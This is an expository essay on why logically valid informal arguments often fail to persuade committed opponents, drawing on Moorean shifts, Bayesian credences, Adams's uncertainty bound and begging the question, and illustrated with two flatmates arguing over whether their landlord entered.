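# Why Logically Correct Informal Arguments Often Fail to Persuade People Who Disagree

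## What makes an argument correct, and what makes it persuasive

An argument can have no mistakes in its reasoning and still fail to persuade someone who disagrees with its conclusion. Philosophers have mostly asked what an argument must achieve to count as good, and whether people who resist a good one are being unreasonable. Psychologists have given people arguments they dislike and recorded how they respond.

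Ruth and Tom share a flat. They come home from a week away and find the kitchen window open and the front door lock undamaged. Ruth argues that the landlord let himself in. She says that someone came in while they were away, and that whoever it was had a key. She adds that only she, Tom and the landlord have keys, and that neither she nor Tom came in. Tom has rented from the landlord for ten years, and the landlord has always phoned before visiting. Tom agrees that the conclusion follows from Ruth's premises, but he still believes the landlord was never there. He says a former tenant may have kept a key, or he and Ruth may have left the window open themselves.

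Ruth has made no logical error, and Tom does not accuse her of one. If everything she said is true, he is wrong. The remaining questions are what he can still disagree with and whether his disagreement is justified.

### Validity, soundness and ordinary language

*Arguments* (Metcalf, 2022) defines an argument, for beginners, as a set of statements (the premises) that someone offers in support of another statement (the conclusion). *Arguing with Arguments* (Siegel, 2023) distinguishes three uses of the word: the abstract structure of premises and conclusion, the act of stating that structure, and the social activity of exchanging reasons. Validity and soundness are properties of the abstract structure.

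A valid argument is one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. The textbook case is that all people are mortal, Socrates is a person, and therefore Socrates is mortal. Put "left-handed" in place of "mortal" and the argument remains valid, though its first premise is now false. A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true. A logician can check validity without leaving the desk, whereas checking soundness takes whatever it takes to check the premises, which for Ruth might mean asking the letting agent how many keys exist. This is why Tom can grant that her argument is valid and deny that it is sound. In fact he has to deny it: anyone who believes that the conclusion of a valid argument is false must, to be consistent, hold that at least one premise is false, even if they cannot say which. (Philosophers call it a Moorean shift when someone rejects a premise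 because the conclusion seems false.)

Ruth's argument is also informal, like nearly all arguments outside mathematics and logic. She puts it in ordinary language, where the meaning of a phrase can shift partway through an argument. Her argument is valid if "had a key" means the same thing throughout. If it means "had one in hand that day" when she talks about the intruder, but "received one at the start of the lease" when she counts the key holders, the argument only looks valid.

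She also leaves premises out. She concludes from the undamaged lock that the intruder had a key, which assumes that nobody picked the lock. She concludes from the open window that someone came in at all, which assumes that they had shut the window before going out. People rarely state such assumptions, partly because stating all of them would make a conversation endless.

Some of Ruth's steps are also only probable. An open window makes a visitor likely but doesn't prove there was one. If she relies on three independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 73 percent.

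One way to assess the form of an argument like this is to write out the missing premises until the argument becomes valid. Another is to leave the probable steps as they are and ask whether the premises, if true, make the conclusion as probable as the arguer claims. Siegel's standard, that an argument is good to the extent that its premises make it rational to believe the conclusion, is close to the second. Tom's doubt remains either way, so the choice matters less than it might seem. Adding the missing premise makes an argument valid but no more convincing. Ruth can turn "the window is open, so someone came in" into a valid argument by adding "an open window always means that someone came in", but Tom will doubt this premise exactly as much as he doubted the original step.

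### Three standards of success

Siegel includes the remark "That's a good argument. It sure persuaded me!" among his examples of how people use the word "argument". He classes it as a report of the speaker's reaction, and persuasive effect is only one of several measures he finds people using. Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, finds it too simple to define good arguments as those that are sound or strong in some other way, because it is often unclear whether an argument is sound and people argue for different purposes. An argument can be judged by at least three standards: whether it is sound, whether it would convince a neutral and reasonable listener, and whether it convinces a committed opponent, meaning someone who already believes that the conclusion is false.

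Soundness is an attractive standard because it does not depend on whether a stubborn listener accepts the argument. The philosopher Robert Maydole, writing in 2009 on attempts to prove God's existence by reason alone, said he aimed "not to convince" but to show that some of these arguments are sound and do not beg the question. *Maydole on Ontological Arguments*, a critical reply, accepts that any argument meeting both conditions should count as successful, but disputes that Maydole's arguments meet them. The second condition is necessary because "The landlord came in, therefore the landlord came in" is sound if he did come in, but useless. The larger problem is that people who disagree about an argument's conclusion will also disagree about whether it is sound, so soundness cannot settle their dispute.

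The view at the other extreme is that a successful argument must persuade its opponents. In *Arguing about Gods*, Oppy defends a version of this view for long-running controversies, on which a successful argument ought to persuade everyone who has so far failed to accept its conclusion. He concedes that this standard is very high, but argues that a lower one would oblige people to say that there are successful arguments for conclusions they themselves reject. Because Oppy says "ought", an argument could meet his standard even if every actual opponent remained unpersuaded, provided that they should have been persuaded.

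The best-known proposal for an intermediate standard comes from Peter van Inwagen, a metaphysician and a Christian, in *The Problem of Evil* (2006). To judge whether the existence of terrible suffering gives a successful argument against the existence of God, he needed a definition of success. He rejected the idea that a successful argument must compel anyone who understands it. He also rejected the idea that it must convert the other debater, because he doubted that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could convert a determined opponent, however rational. *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2007) agrees on the second point, arguing that nobody would ever make progress on a contentious question if debaters could use only premises that a committed opponent would grant.

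According to Hu's *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*, van Inwagen counts an argument for a claim as successful if someone could use it in a debate, under ideal circumstances, to convince an audience of ideal agnostics while an ideal opponent does everything rational to prevent it. The agnostics start with no leaning either way, but they want to know whether the claim is true. They and the debaters have the highest possible intelligence and logical skill, complete intellectual honesty, and unlimited time and patience.

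This moves Tom out of the audience and makes him the opposing debater. His refusal to believe Ruth no longer counts against her; her success depends on whether his objections leave the strangers in the audience in doubt. She may even rely on premises that he rejects. Hanna points out that in this setting Tom gains nothing by complaining that Ruth has begged the question; if the audience might accept her premise, he has to give them a reason not to.

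Success in this sense does not guarantee a true conclusion. Van Inwagen draws the agnostics from a particular time and culture and lets them keep its common beliefs, some of which may be false. He grants that an argument for the infinity of space might have convinced an eighteenth-century audience but would fail today.

Van Inwagen concludes that no philosophical argument for a substantive conclusion succeeds by this standard. Fischer and Tognazzini find it odd that he faults stricter standards because nothing could meet them, then adopts one with the same result. Hanna suspects that the trouble lies in how much evidence the agnostic audience needs, which van Inwagen left vague. Van Inwagen compares this audience to a criminal jury, which must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Many more arguments would pass if the agnostics used the standard of a civil court, which may require only that a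 claim be more likely true than not.

In "Are There Any Successful Philosophical Arguments?" (2017), Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly object to the idea of an audience of ideal agnostics. As Hu reconstructs their objection, an obviously valid argument from a few generally known premises to a substantive philosophical conclusion is successful if any argument is. But ideally rational listeners would already know the premises and see what follows from them, so they would believe the conclusion before the debate began. There could then be no ideal agnostics to convert, and the argument would fail van Inwagen's test. McGrath and Kelly conclude that the test is a bad one because a perfect argument fails it.

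Hu answers that a person can know two things without connecting them. Most people know that flowers are the reproductive structures of plants and that mourners send flowers to graves, but few have concluded that mourners send plants' reproductive structures to graves. An ideal agnostic might be flawless at seeing what follows from premises considered together, but only ordinarily good at thinking to consider them together. McGrath and Kelly can reply that a listener with endless time and patience could work through every small combination of known facts. Hu suggests giving the agnostics endless time only once the debate starts. This saves the definition but looks ad hoc. The underlying observation is still a good one, because real arguments often work by connecting things the listener already believed.

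John Keller rejects the imaginary audience. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Being, Freedom, and Method*, he holds that an argument succeeds for a particular person if that person knows it to be sound, so the same argument can succeed for Ruth and fail for Tom. Hu thinks that standards tied to real listeners have absurd results. Under such standards, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would succeed among mathematicians and fail among politicians who cannot follow it. But nobody can hold van Inwagen's debate. The reviewer, who shares van Inwagen's belief in God, remarks that only God has a real chance of knowing what an ideal audience would decide. In practice people guess, and they probably guess that the agnostics would side with them.

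### Belief by degrees

All of these standards treat persuasion as a switch from not believing to believing. Fischer and Tognazzini suggest a looser standard, by which an argument has some success if it makes a neutral listener even slightly more inclined to accept the claim. Probabilities are the usual way to make this exact. A person's credence in a claim is their confidence in it, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Their prior is their credence before taking a given argument or piece of evidence into account.

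How far evidence should move them depends on its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The calculation is simplest with odds. A credence of 0.05 is the same as odds of 1 to 19, one part for the claim and nineteen against. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Tom's prior probability that the landlord came in that week is 0.05, because of the ten years of phone calls, while Ruth, who has never trusted the landlord, starts at 0.5. They agree that the probability of an open window is 0.5 if he came in, since he likes to air the place, and 0.05 if he did not, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Later a neighbour mentions seeing the landlord's car outside on the Wednesday. Suppose this evidence also has a likelihood ratio of 10 and is independent of the window.

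| | Prior credence | After the window | After the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.50 (odds 1 to 1) | 0.91 (10 to 1) | 0.99 (100 to 1) |
| Tom | 0.05 (odds 1 to 19) | 0.34 (10 to 19) | 0.84 (100 to 19) |

After seeing the window, Ruth is nearly certain that the landlord came in, and Tom still thinks she is probably wrong. Neither has made a mistake. They saw the same evidence, agreed on its strength and applied the same rule. Tom's credence has risen almost sevenfold, but if Ruth asks him whether the landlord came in, he will still say no, and she may well conclude that he hasn't listened.

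They might also disagree about the ratio. If Tom remembers how often they forget to close that window, he may put the chance of finding it open without a visit at 0.25. The ratio then drops to 2, and his credence rises to only about 0.1. If his prior had been exactly 0, no evidence of finite strength could have raised it.

Bayes' rule describes the effect of new evidence, but Tom was standing in the same kitchen as Ruth and already knew much of what she told him. As McGrath and Kelly argued about ideal listeners, hearing known facts in a better order would change nothing for a reasoner whose credences already fitted together perfectly. Tom is not that kind of reasoner, and he may never have connected the lock with the number of keys until Ruth did.

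### Mill's expectation

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic statement of confidence in argument. Mill estimates that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any question that is not self-evident, and he asks why human opinion is nevertheless, on the whole, as reasonable as it is. His answer is that people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. Experience alone is not enough, because few facts have a clear meaning without commentary. Mill writes that "wrong opinions and practices gradually yield to fact and argument", provided that people encounter those facts and arguments, and he builds his case for free speech on this claim.

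Dutilh Novaes, in *Can arguments change minds?*, finds two claims in Mill: that people do change their minds in response to compelling arguments, and that they end up with better beliefs for having weighed the reasons. She considers him too optimistic, in part because people choose whom to listen to. Because Mill wrote "gradually", one evening in which Tom fails to change his mind is no evidence against the claim, and in the table Tom does change his mind, at the second piece of evidence. A counterexample would be a person, or better a population, whose wrong opinion persisted or hardened as good arguments against it accumulated.

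In *The Subjection of Women*, Mill argued for equality between the sexes and explained why he expected to persuade few people. Refuting an argument may weaken an opinion that rests on it, but an opinion rooted in feeling, he says, "gains rather than loses in stability" when the weight of argument is against it. The worse its adherents do in debate, the surer they become that their feeling has some deeper ground that the arguments do not reach. Because the feeling remains, they keep finding new arguments to replace the refuted ones.

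Mill's two passages are compatible if argument can change some opinions but not others, depending on why people hold them. An outsider may find it hard to tell which kind of opinion someone has. For example, ten years of phone calls are evidence about the landlord's habits, and they are probably also why Tom likes him.

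## Rejecting a premise instead of accepting the conclusion

Tom accepts Ruth's reasoning but not her conclusion, so he has to find fault with a premise. He suggests that a former tenant may have kept a key, or that nobody came in and the window stood open all week. He has no evidence for either. He started from his belief that the landlord stayed away and worked backwards to a premise he could reject, and Ruth may well see this as cheating.

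### One argument in two directions

Tom's and Ruth's inferences are both valid. They agree that if all of Ruth's premises are true, then the landlord came in. Ruth accepts the premises and infers that the landlord came in. This is modus ponens, the inference from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". Tom denies that the landlord came in and infers that at least one premise is false. This is modus tollens, the inference from "if A, then B" and "not B" to "not A". Philosophers say that one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens, and *One Man's Modus Ponens* collects dozens of examples.

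A valid argument proves only that its premises and the denial of its conclusion cannot all be true. Anyone who accepts the proof must reject at least one of these, but can choose which. Lycan, in *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, concludes that a deductive proof "can be no more than an invitation to compare plausibility". His example is the idealist philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart's argument that time is unreal. If time is unreal, then nobody has ever had breakfast before lunch. But a person who always eats breakfast first, and remembers doing so today, has excellent grounds for believing that this happened. McTaggart's argument depends on abstract premises, such as the claim that being past or future is a property an event has by itself, and Lycan says McTaggart gave no evidence for that claim. Lycan would keep the belief about breakfast, and says he could be sure that one of the premises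 was false without knowing exactly what they were.

### Moore's answer to the skeptic

The Moorean shift is named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who used this kind of reasoning against skeptics about the external world. These skeptics hold that nobody can know physical objects exist, because a dreamer could have the same experiences. Moore replied in *Proof of an External World* (1939) by holding up his hands. He said that here was one hand and here was another, so two hands exist, and therefore external things exist.

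Moore required three things of a proof: the premises must differ from the conclusion, the person giving the proof must know them to be true, and the conclusion must follow. He thought his proof met all three conditions and that people settle ordinary questions the same way. For example, a proofreader can prove to a doubter that a page contains three misprints by pointing to each one. Moore admitted that he could not prove his premises. A listener who suspected that one of his hands was artificial could touch it to check, but Moore could not prove in general that he had a hand without proving that he was not dreaming. He held that a person can know things without being able to prove them.

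This proof does not engage with the skeptic's own argument. Later philosophers in Moore's tradition took that argument and reversed it. Baumann (2009), in *Was Moore a Moorean*, sets out the two versions, which in plain words are these:

| | Skeptic | Moorean |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | I do not know that I am not dreaming. | I know that I have hands. |
| Second premise | If I do not know that I am not dreaming, I do not know that I have hands. | If I know that I have hands, I know that I am not dreaming. |
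| Conclusion | I do not know that I have hands. | I know that I am not dreaming. |

The two versions of the second premise are logically equivalent, so both sides accept it. They disagree only about the first premise, and each side's first premise is the denial of the other side's conclusion. To choose between the two arguments, a listener has to decide whether it is more certain that they know they have hands or that they do not know they are awake.

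Moore discussed four assumptions that had led Bertrand Russell to a skeptical conclusion. He agreed with three of them, but he was less certain of any of those three than he was that he knew the object in front of him was a pencil.

Moore was less firm about dreaming. Baumann points out that Moore claimed in 1940 to know that he was not dreaming, but in "Certainty" (1941) could not decide whether he knew it. Moore also observed there that the skeptic's argument can be reversed: if he knows that he is standing up, then he knows that he is not dreaming. Baumann also objects that even if "I have hands" is more certain than anything the skeptic says, it may not be certain enough to count as knowledge. Lycan avoids this objection by comparing the knowledge claim itself with the skeptic's premises: "I know that I have hands" is more plausible than they are. Baumann replies that nobody has a theory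 of reasons that would justify ranking common sense above philosophy in general. Lycan thinks that people can make particular comparisons without such a theory, just as they can tell that drinking water is more common than drinking Laphroaig.

### A good use of the shift, and a dogmatic one

In 2011 physicists reported measurements in which neutrinos, a kind of subatomic particle, appeared to travel faster than light. Instead of accepting that they had, many physicists rejected the premise that the timing was accurate. They did so before anyone could explain what was wrong with it, and investigators later found a timing error. *One Man's Modus Ponens* gives this as an excellent case for rejecting a premise. A great many independent observations supported the speed limit, and only one experiment contradicted it.

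The same essay describes a case where the shift led people to a wrong conclusion. Some ancient Greek astronomers proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to change position over the year (stellar parallax), unless all the stars are enormously far away. Nobody could see any parallax. Critics found the required distance absurd and rejected the theory, but the stars really are that far away. The critics' reasoning was valid, but they were too confident about how far away a star could be, given how little evidence they had.

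Rejecting a premise can also protect a belief from almost any evidence. Thomas Nagel's 2012 review of a book by the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in The New York Review of Books, describes how Plantinga defends belief in the resurrection of Jesus against the evidence of biology. Plantinga holds that beliefs from faith, like those from memory and perception, need no support from other beliefs. He compares the believer to someone who is accused of a crime on very convincing evidence but remembers not committing it. The accused may reasonably trust this memory, although nobody else has access to it. Plantinga argues that general biological evidence, likewise, should not dissuade a Christian who believes in the resurrection by faith.

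Plantinga accepts that contrary evidence is sometimes strong enough to show that a memory is false. He accepts that evidence can affect faith in a similar way, usually by changing how believers interpret the Bible. He does not take the biblical chronology of creation literally, but he suggests in a footnote that people whose faith includes a literal chronology can regard the evidence against it as systematically misleading. Nagel, an atheist, remarks that one would expect Plantinga to hope to avoid this consequence.

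Logic alone cannot separate the creationist from the accused person, or from the physicists who doubted the neutrino timing. All of them hold on to a belief and infer that something in the case against it is wrong. The difference lies in what supports the belief. A jury also thinks that people usually remember whether they have committed a crime, so the jurors can see why an innocent person would reject the evidence, even if they don't believe this one. People outside the creationist's faith have no comparable reason to trust its source. The accused also has to explain away the evidence in a single case, whereas the creationist has to say that rocks, fossils and starlight all mislead, and to expect the next discovery to mislead as well. (An added claim of this sort is a protective hypothesis.)

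### How doubts about premises add up

In practice, people are rarely certain of a premise. In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) describes a student, John, who reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. He meets Bright hurrying the other way, infers that Dullard is lecturing, and goes to the pub. His friend Mary objects that he cannot be sure of either premise, because the notice may be wrong or Bright may have been lying. This raises the question of how sure John can be of his conclusion.

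The answer is usually credited to the philosopher Ernest Adams, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with first establishing it, in 1966. Define the uncertainty of a claim as 1 minus its probability. For any valid argument:

uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises

If John is 99 percent sure of each premise, he must be at least 98 percent sure that Dullard is lecturing. Edgington explains why with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. If both matches lie lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7. The lengths of the matches represent the probabilities of two premises, and the overlap represents the probability that both are true. The conclusion is true whenever both premises are, so its probability is at least 0.7.

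This bound is reassuring when an argument has a few nearly certain premises, but much less so when it has many. If ten premises each have a probability of 0.95, their uncertainties add up to 0.5, so the conclusion is only guaranteed a probability of at least 0.5. Twenty such premises guarantee nothing. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that if every premise is essential to the argument, no better general guarantee is possible. The bound holds whether or not the premises are independent. If the ten premises are independent, the chance that all are true is about 0.60, and the conclusion is at least that probable.

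An arguer can do better by choosing a conclusion that does not depend on every premise being true. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. Concluding that exactly 629 are Democrats would be unsafe, because one false answer could make that wrong. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats would still be true even if a number of answers were false.

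The bound also shows how much an opponent must doubt the premises. Someone with a credence of 0.05 in the conclusion has an uncertainty of 0.95 about it, and the uncertainties of the premises must add up to at least that much. If there are two premises, the opponent must give at least one of them a credence of 0.525 or lower. If there are ten, the opponent can give every one of them a credence of 0.905. If the arguer then asks which premise is false, the opponent can honestly answer that each is very probably true, which the arguer may mistake for evasion.

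For the same reason, Lycan's comparison needs care when an argument is long. A listener could consistently have a credence of 0.91 in each of ten premises and 0.90 in the denial of the conclusion. The denial is then the least plausible of the eleven claims, yet the listener may keep it. The listener should compare the denial with the claim that all ten premises are true.

### Two listeners

Adams's bound limits which credences fit together, but it does not determine how a person should revise credences that turn out not to fit. A simple model illustrates one way to do so. Suppose an argument has two premises, and two listeners each have a credence of 0.9 in each premise. The neutral listener starts with a credence of 0.5 in the conclusion, and the opponent starts with 0.05. Neither has noticed any connection between the three claims, so both treat them as independent. Then an arguer shows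 them that the premises entail the conclusion.

Edgington explains that recognizing that one claim entails another means giving zero probability to the first being true and the second false. So each listener must rule out the case in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The neutral listener had given this case a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405. Ruling it out leaves 0.595, which includes the 0.5 for cases in which the conclusion is true. The listener's new credence in the conclusion is therefore 0.5 / 0.595, or 0.84.

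The opponent had given the same case a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.7695. Ruling it out leaves 0.2305, so the opponent's credence in the conclusion rises from 0.05 to 0.05 / 0.2305, or 0.22. The opponent's credence in each premise falls from 0.9 to (0.9 − 0.7695) / 0.2305, or 0.57, because the excluded case made up most of the probability that the premise was true.

| | Neutral listener | Opponent |
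|---|---|---|
| Conclusion, before | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conclusion, after | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Each premise, before | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Each premise, after | 0.83 | 0.57 |

The opponent now thinks the conclusion is more than four times as likely as before, but their confidence in the premises has changed more. An hour ago they would have readily agreed to both premises, and now they think each is only a little more likely than not. The arguer might suspect bad faith, but the opponent followed the same rule as the other listener.

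The argument works like evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5.3. The listener has to rule out 81 percent of the possibilities in which the conclusion is false and none of those in which it is true, so the ratio is 1 to 0.19. Ten independent premises, each with a probability of 0.95, give a ratio of only about 2.5, which would raise the opponent's probability for the conclusion from 0.05 to 0.12.

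When an opponent finds one premise less credible than the other, seeing the argument lowers their credence in that premise more. Suppose the opponent starts with credences of 0.99 and 0.80 in the two premises. Once the opponent sees that the premises entail the conclusion, the first credence falls only to 0.96, while the second falls to 0.19. An arguer who wants to know where an opponent will resist should probably look for the premise the opponent finds least credible.

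The model makes some strong assumptions. It treats the discovery of an entailment as if it were new information about the world, whereas standard probability theory describes reasoners who have already noticed every entailment. It also assumes that listeners are certain the argument is valid and learn nothing from the arguer's choice to make it. The most important assumption is independence. Adams and Levine regard such assumptions as inductive, meaning that logic alone cannot justify them, and a listener who had half-noticed the connection would start with different probabilities. Finally, the model uses every starting credence without considering how well supported it is. An opponent who had checked the premises carefully but had only a hunch about the conclusion would do better to reconsider the hunch than to do this calculation.

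### Begging the question

An opponent who rejects a premise often accuses the arguer of begging the question, which means assuming what the argument was supposed to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, in which unlimited freedom of speech is said to be good for the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone be free to say what they think without limit. The premise merely restates the conclusion.

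Circular arguments are valid and may be sound, so *Circular Arguments Analysis* (2006) concludes that validity and circularity cannot explain what is wrong with them. Aristotle treated the fault both as a failure to give someone knowledge and as a violation of the rules of debate, in which a speaker asks the other side to concede the point at issue. According to *Epistemic and Dialectical Models*, whether an argument begs the question depends on whether it succeeds in proving something in the case at hand.

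This complaint is easy to overuse. The premises of a valid argument can't all be true unless the conclusion is, so an opponent can always say that the arguer is assuming too much. If that were enough, every valid argument would beg the question. A more useful test is whether a listener could have reason to accept the premises without first accepting the conclusion. Ruth's premise about the keys passes this test, since Tom could ask the letting agent how many there are without having a view on where the landlord was. The premise "The person who came in was the landlord" would fail it.

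Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with Moore's proof of an external world. *The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright 2007) discusses a diagnosis that Wright had defended earlier. On this view, seeing a hand gives a person grounds for believing that there is a hand only if they are already entitled to believe in an external world, so the proof cannot provide that entitlement. *Quel est le problème de l'argument de Moore*, a French translation of an English essay by James Pryor, argues that Moore's reasoning can add to a person's justification for believing in an external world. On Pryor's view, the proof cannot persuade someone who already doubts that there is an external world, because that person will also doubt that seeing a hand is a good reason to believe there is a hand.

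Pryor's distinction applies well beyond Moore. An argument can give one person a good reason to believe its conclusion and be useless against another person's doubts. Wright describes defenders of Moore who admit that the proof may not persuade a skeptic but say that the skeptic must still respond to it, and that the response may reveal an assumption the skeptic has no good reason to hold. Doulas lists several recent scholars who reject, for different reasons, the charge that Moore begged the question.

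### Granting the premises but not the step

Tom rejects a premise, but he accepts the step from Ruth's premises to her conclusion. In fact he relies on it: without "if A, then B", he could not get from the landlord's absence to a false premise. A stranger kind of resistance appears in a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll, published in the journal *Mind* in 1895. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise consider a small piece of geometry:

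- (A) If two lengths both match a third, they match each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both match a third length.
- (Z) Those two sides match each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z must be true if they are, and asks Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant another claim, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, and Achilles writes it down. But the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z, because that would require a further claim, D: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D too and still doesn't accept Z. When the narrator returns months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

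Achilles keeps treating a rule of inference as another premise. To infer Z from A and B, a person has to draw the conclusion, and accepting more statements, however many, is not the same as drawing it. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that nobody published a reply to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, although it is now a classic in the philosophy of logic.

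Few real opponents behave like the Tortoise when an argument is this simple. People do misjudge the validity of more complicated arguments, and experiments on belief bias show that the believability of the conclusion affects their judgement. But Tom differs from the Tortoise. If Ruth spelled out every step of her argument, he would agree that each one follows, because his objection is to a premise.

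### What the opponent owes in return

In *Good and Real*, quoted in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, Gary Drescher distinguishes countering an argument, which means giving another argument for the opposite conclusion, from invalidating it, which means showing that a step does not follow or that a premise is false. In his sense, even a logically valid argument can be invalidated if it has a false premise. Drescher compares a paradox to adding up a table of numbers by rows and then by columns and getting two different totals. There must be a mistake somewhere, but checking the row total again will not show where it is.

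Invalidating an argument does not prove that its conclusion is false, because there may be other reasons to believe it. Countering an argument with one for the opposite conclusion does not identify the mistake in the original, if there is one. Drescher thinks this explains why some disputes become repetitive. Each side offers a counterargument and believes it has settled the matter, but the other side has not been shown a mistake in its own argument, so it repeats that argument. For example, Tom could keep saying that the landlord always phones first, while Ruth keeps saying that only three people have keys.

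A Moorean shift by itself gives the opponent a reason to think that some premise is false, but it doesn't show which one or why. Lycan considers this enough to rebut the skeptic, though he agrees with the epistemologist Michael Williams that it is not illuminating. He welcomes Gilbert Harman's more ambitious project of collecting attractive skeptical arguments and working out which premise of each to deny, and why, in order to learn something about knowledge. But a person can reasonably reject a conclusion before working this out. In physics, Bell's theorem derives a conclusion from several plausible premises, and experiments have refuted that conclusion. Physicists therefore know that at least one premise is false, but they have not agreed on which. Some reject the idea that a measurement has a single outcome, for example, while others reject the idea that distant particles cannot affect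 each other instantly.

Still, someone who does name a premise has to accept what follows from rejecting it. The psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that used his field's standard methods and appeared to show extrasensory perception. A reader who is sure that extrasensory perception doesn't exist can conclude that these methods sometimes produce impressive results when there is no real effect. But that reader should then be less confident in other findings from the same methods, including welcome ones. Likewise, if Tom really thinks a former tenant may have kept a key, he should want the lock changed. If he doesn't, he probably doesn't believe his own explanation.

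The opponent's reason for rejecting the conclusion also can't depend on something the argument calls into question. The philosopher Barry Stroud, whom Lycan discusses, imagines an apprentice detective investigating the murder of a duke in a country house. The duke's secretary supplies a list of everyone who was there, and the apprentice eliminates all of them except the butler. The master detective points out that the list may be incomplete. It would be absurd for the apprentice to reply that it must be complete because the butler did it, since his only grounds for blaming the butler depend on the list. Stroud thinks Moore is in the same position when he appeals to his knowledge of a pencil. Lycan answers that the apprentice made an error anyone can recognize, by trusting a list from a man who was a suspect, and that nobody has shown a comparable error in believing that one has hands.

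Tom's case is somewhere between the two. His reason for thinking the landlord stayed away is that the landlord has always phoned before visiting. But Tom would probably not have known if the landlord had ever come in without phoning while the flat was empty. Ruth would do better to point this out than to repeat her argument about the keys, since it weakens the belief Tom is reasoning backwards from. If he knew instead that the landlord had spent the whole week in hospital, he could confidently reject one of her premises even if he couldn't yet explain the open window.

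## Demanding direct evidence in place of an argument

Tom can also answer Ruth without rejecting a premise. He can tell her that she has only an argument, and that he will believe the landlord came in when she shows him a recording of it. Ruth has no recording. Tom has no recording of the former tenant he suspects either, but he doesn't seem to require one for his own explanation.

A recording would be direct evidence, which shows the disputed fact itself. The open window, the undamaged lock and the number of keys are indirect evidence, which lawyers call circumstantial, and Ruth has to infer the fact from them. The difference is smaller than Tom suggests, because direct evidence also requires some inference. If a recording shows a man in the landlord's coat, Tom must still infer that the man is the landlord and that the date stamp is right. An eyewitness may be mistaken or lying. Some indirect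 evidence leaves almost no room for doubt. Even if nobody measured a driver's speed, a driver who passes two toll gates 100 kilometres apart within half an hour must have reached at least 200 kilometres an hour somewhere between them.

Tom hasn't yet given a reason to doubt Ruth's inference by saying "that's only an argument." He may mean that it has too many weak steps, which would be such a reason, or that he won't weigh her evidence at all until the recording turns up.

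### The missing video

In 2010 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this refusal "the demand for particular proof." One of his examples is a creationist who rejects evolution because nobody has watched apes evolve into humans. A video of the whole process would be strong evidence, but the creationist ignores the evidence biologists already have from fossils, anatomy and biochemistry.

Probability theory seems at first to give the creationist some support. If seeing a piece of evidence would raise a person's credence in a claim, not seeing it must lower that credence at least slightly, because the person's present credence is an average of their credences in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. If one is above the average, the other must be below it. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong as a general rule, and the missing video seems to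 count slightly against evolution.

Yudkowsky answers that it depends on what else the person knows. Imagine a time camera, a device that can film the distant past. The chance that a video exists is then roughly as follows:

| | If humans evolved from apes | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Time cameras exist | High | Low |
| No time cameras exist | Low | Low |

In a world with time cameras, the lack of a video would be strong evidence against evolution. In a world without them, nobody should expect a video whether or not humans evolved, so the lack of one has a likelihood ratio of 1. In symbols:

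P(evolution | no video, no camera) = P(evolution | no camera)

Statisticians say that the missing camera "screens off" the missing video, meaning that once a person knows there was no camera, the lack of video gives them no further evidence about evolution. The lack of cameras could in principle be evidence against evolution, but natural selection doesn't need time cameras to work. So P(evolution | no camera) = P(evolution), and the missing video doesn't change that probability.

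The lack of a video of human evolution should lower confidence in evolution only for someone who is unsure whether time cameras exist. Suppose such a person thinks there is a 2 percent chance that they exist, assumes that any owner would have filmed human evolution by now, and gives evolution a 50 percent chance of being true. On hearing that there is no video, they should lower that 50 percent to about 49.5 percent. When they learn that time cameras don't exist, they should return to 50 percent.

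Yudkowsky adds that even when missing evidence does count against a claim, it is one piece of evidence among many. True claims usually have some weak evidence against them, so an arguer can concede such a piece without conceding the debate.

### How much a missing proof should count

The same calculation works for other proofs. Let d be the probability that somebody would have found the proof by now if the claim is true, and assume that nobody would ever find it if the claim is false. The absence of the proof then has a probability of 1 − d if the claim is true and 1 if it is false, so:

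likelihood ratio of the missing proof = 1 − d

For a listener with a prior of 0.5, this gives:

| d | Likelihood ratio | Credence after learning that the proof is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Large drug trials belong near the bottom of this table. If a drug often harmed patients, a large trial would very probably reveal it, so a trial that finds no harm is good evidence that the drug is safe.

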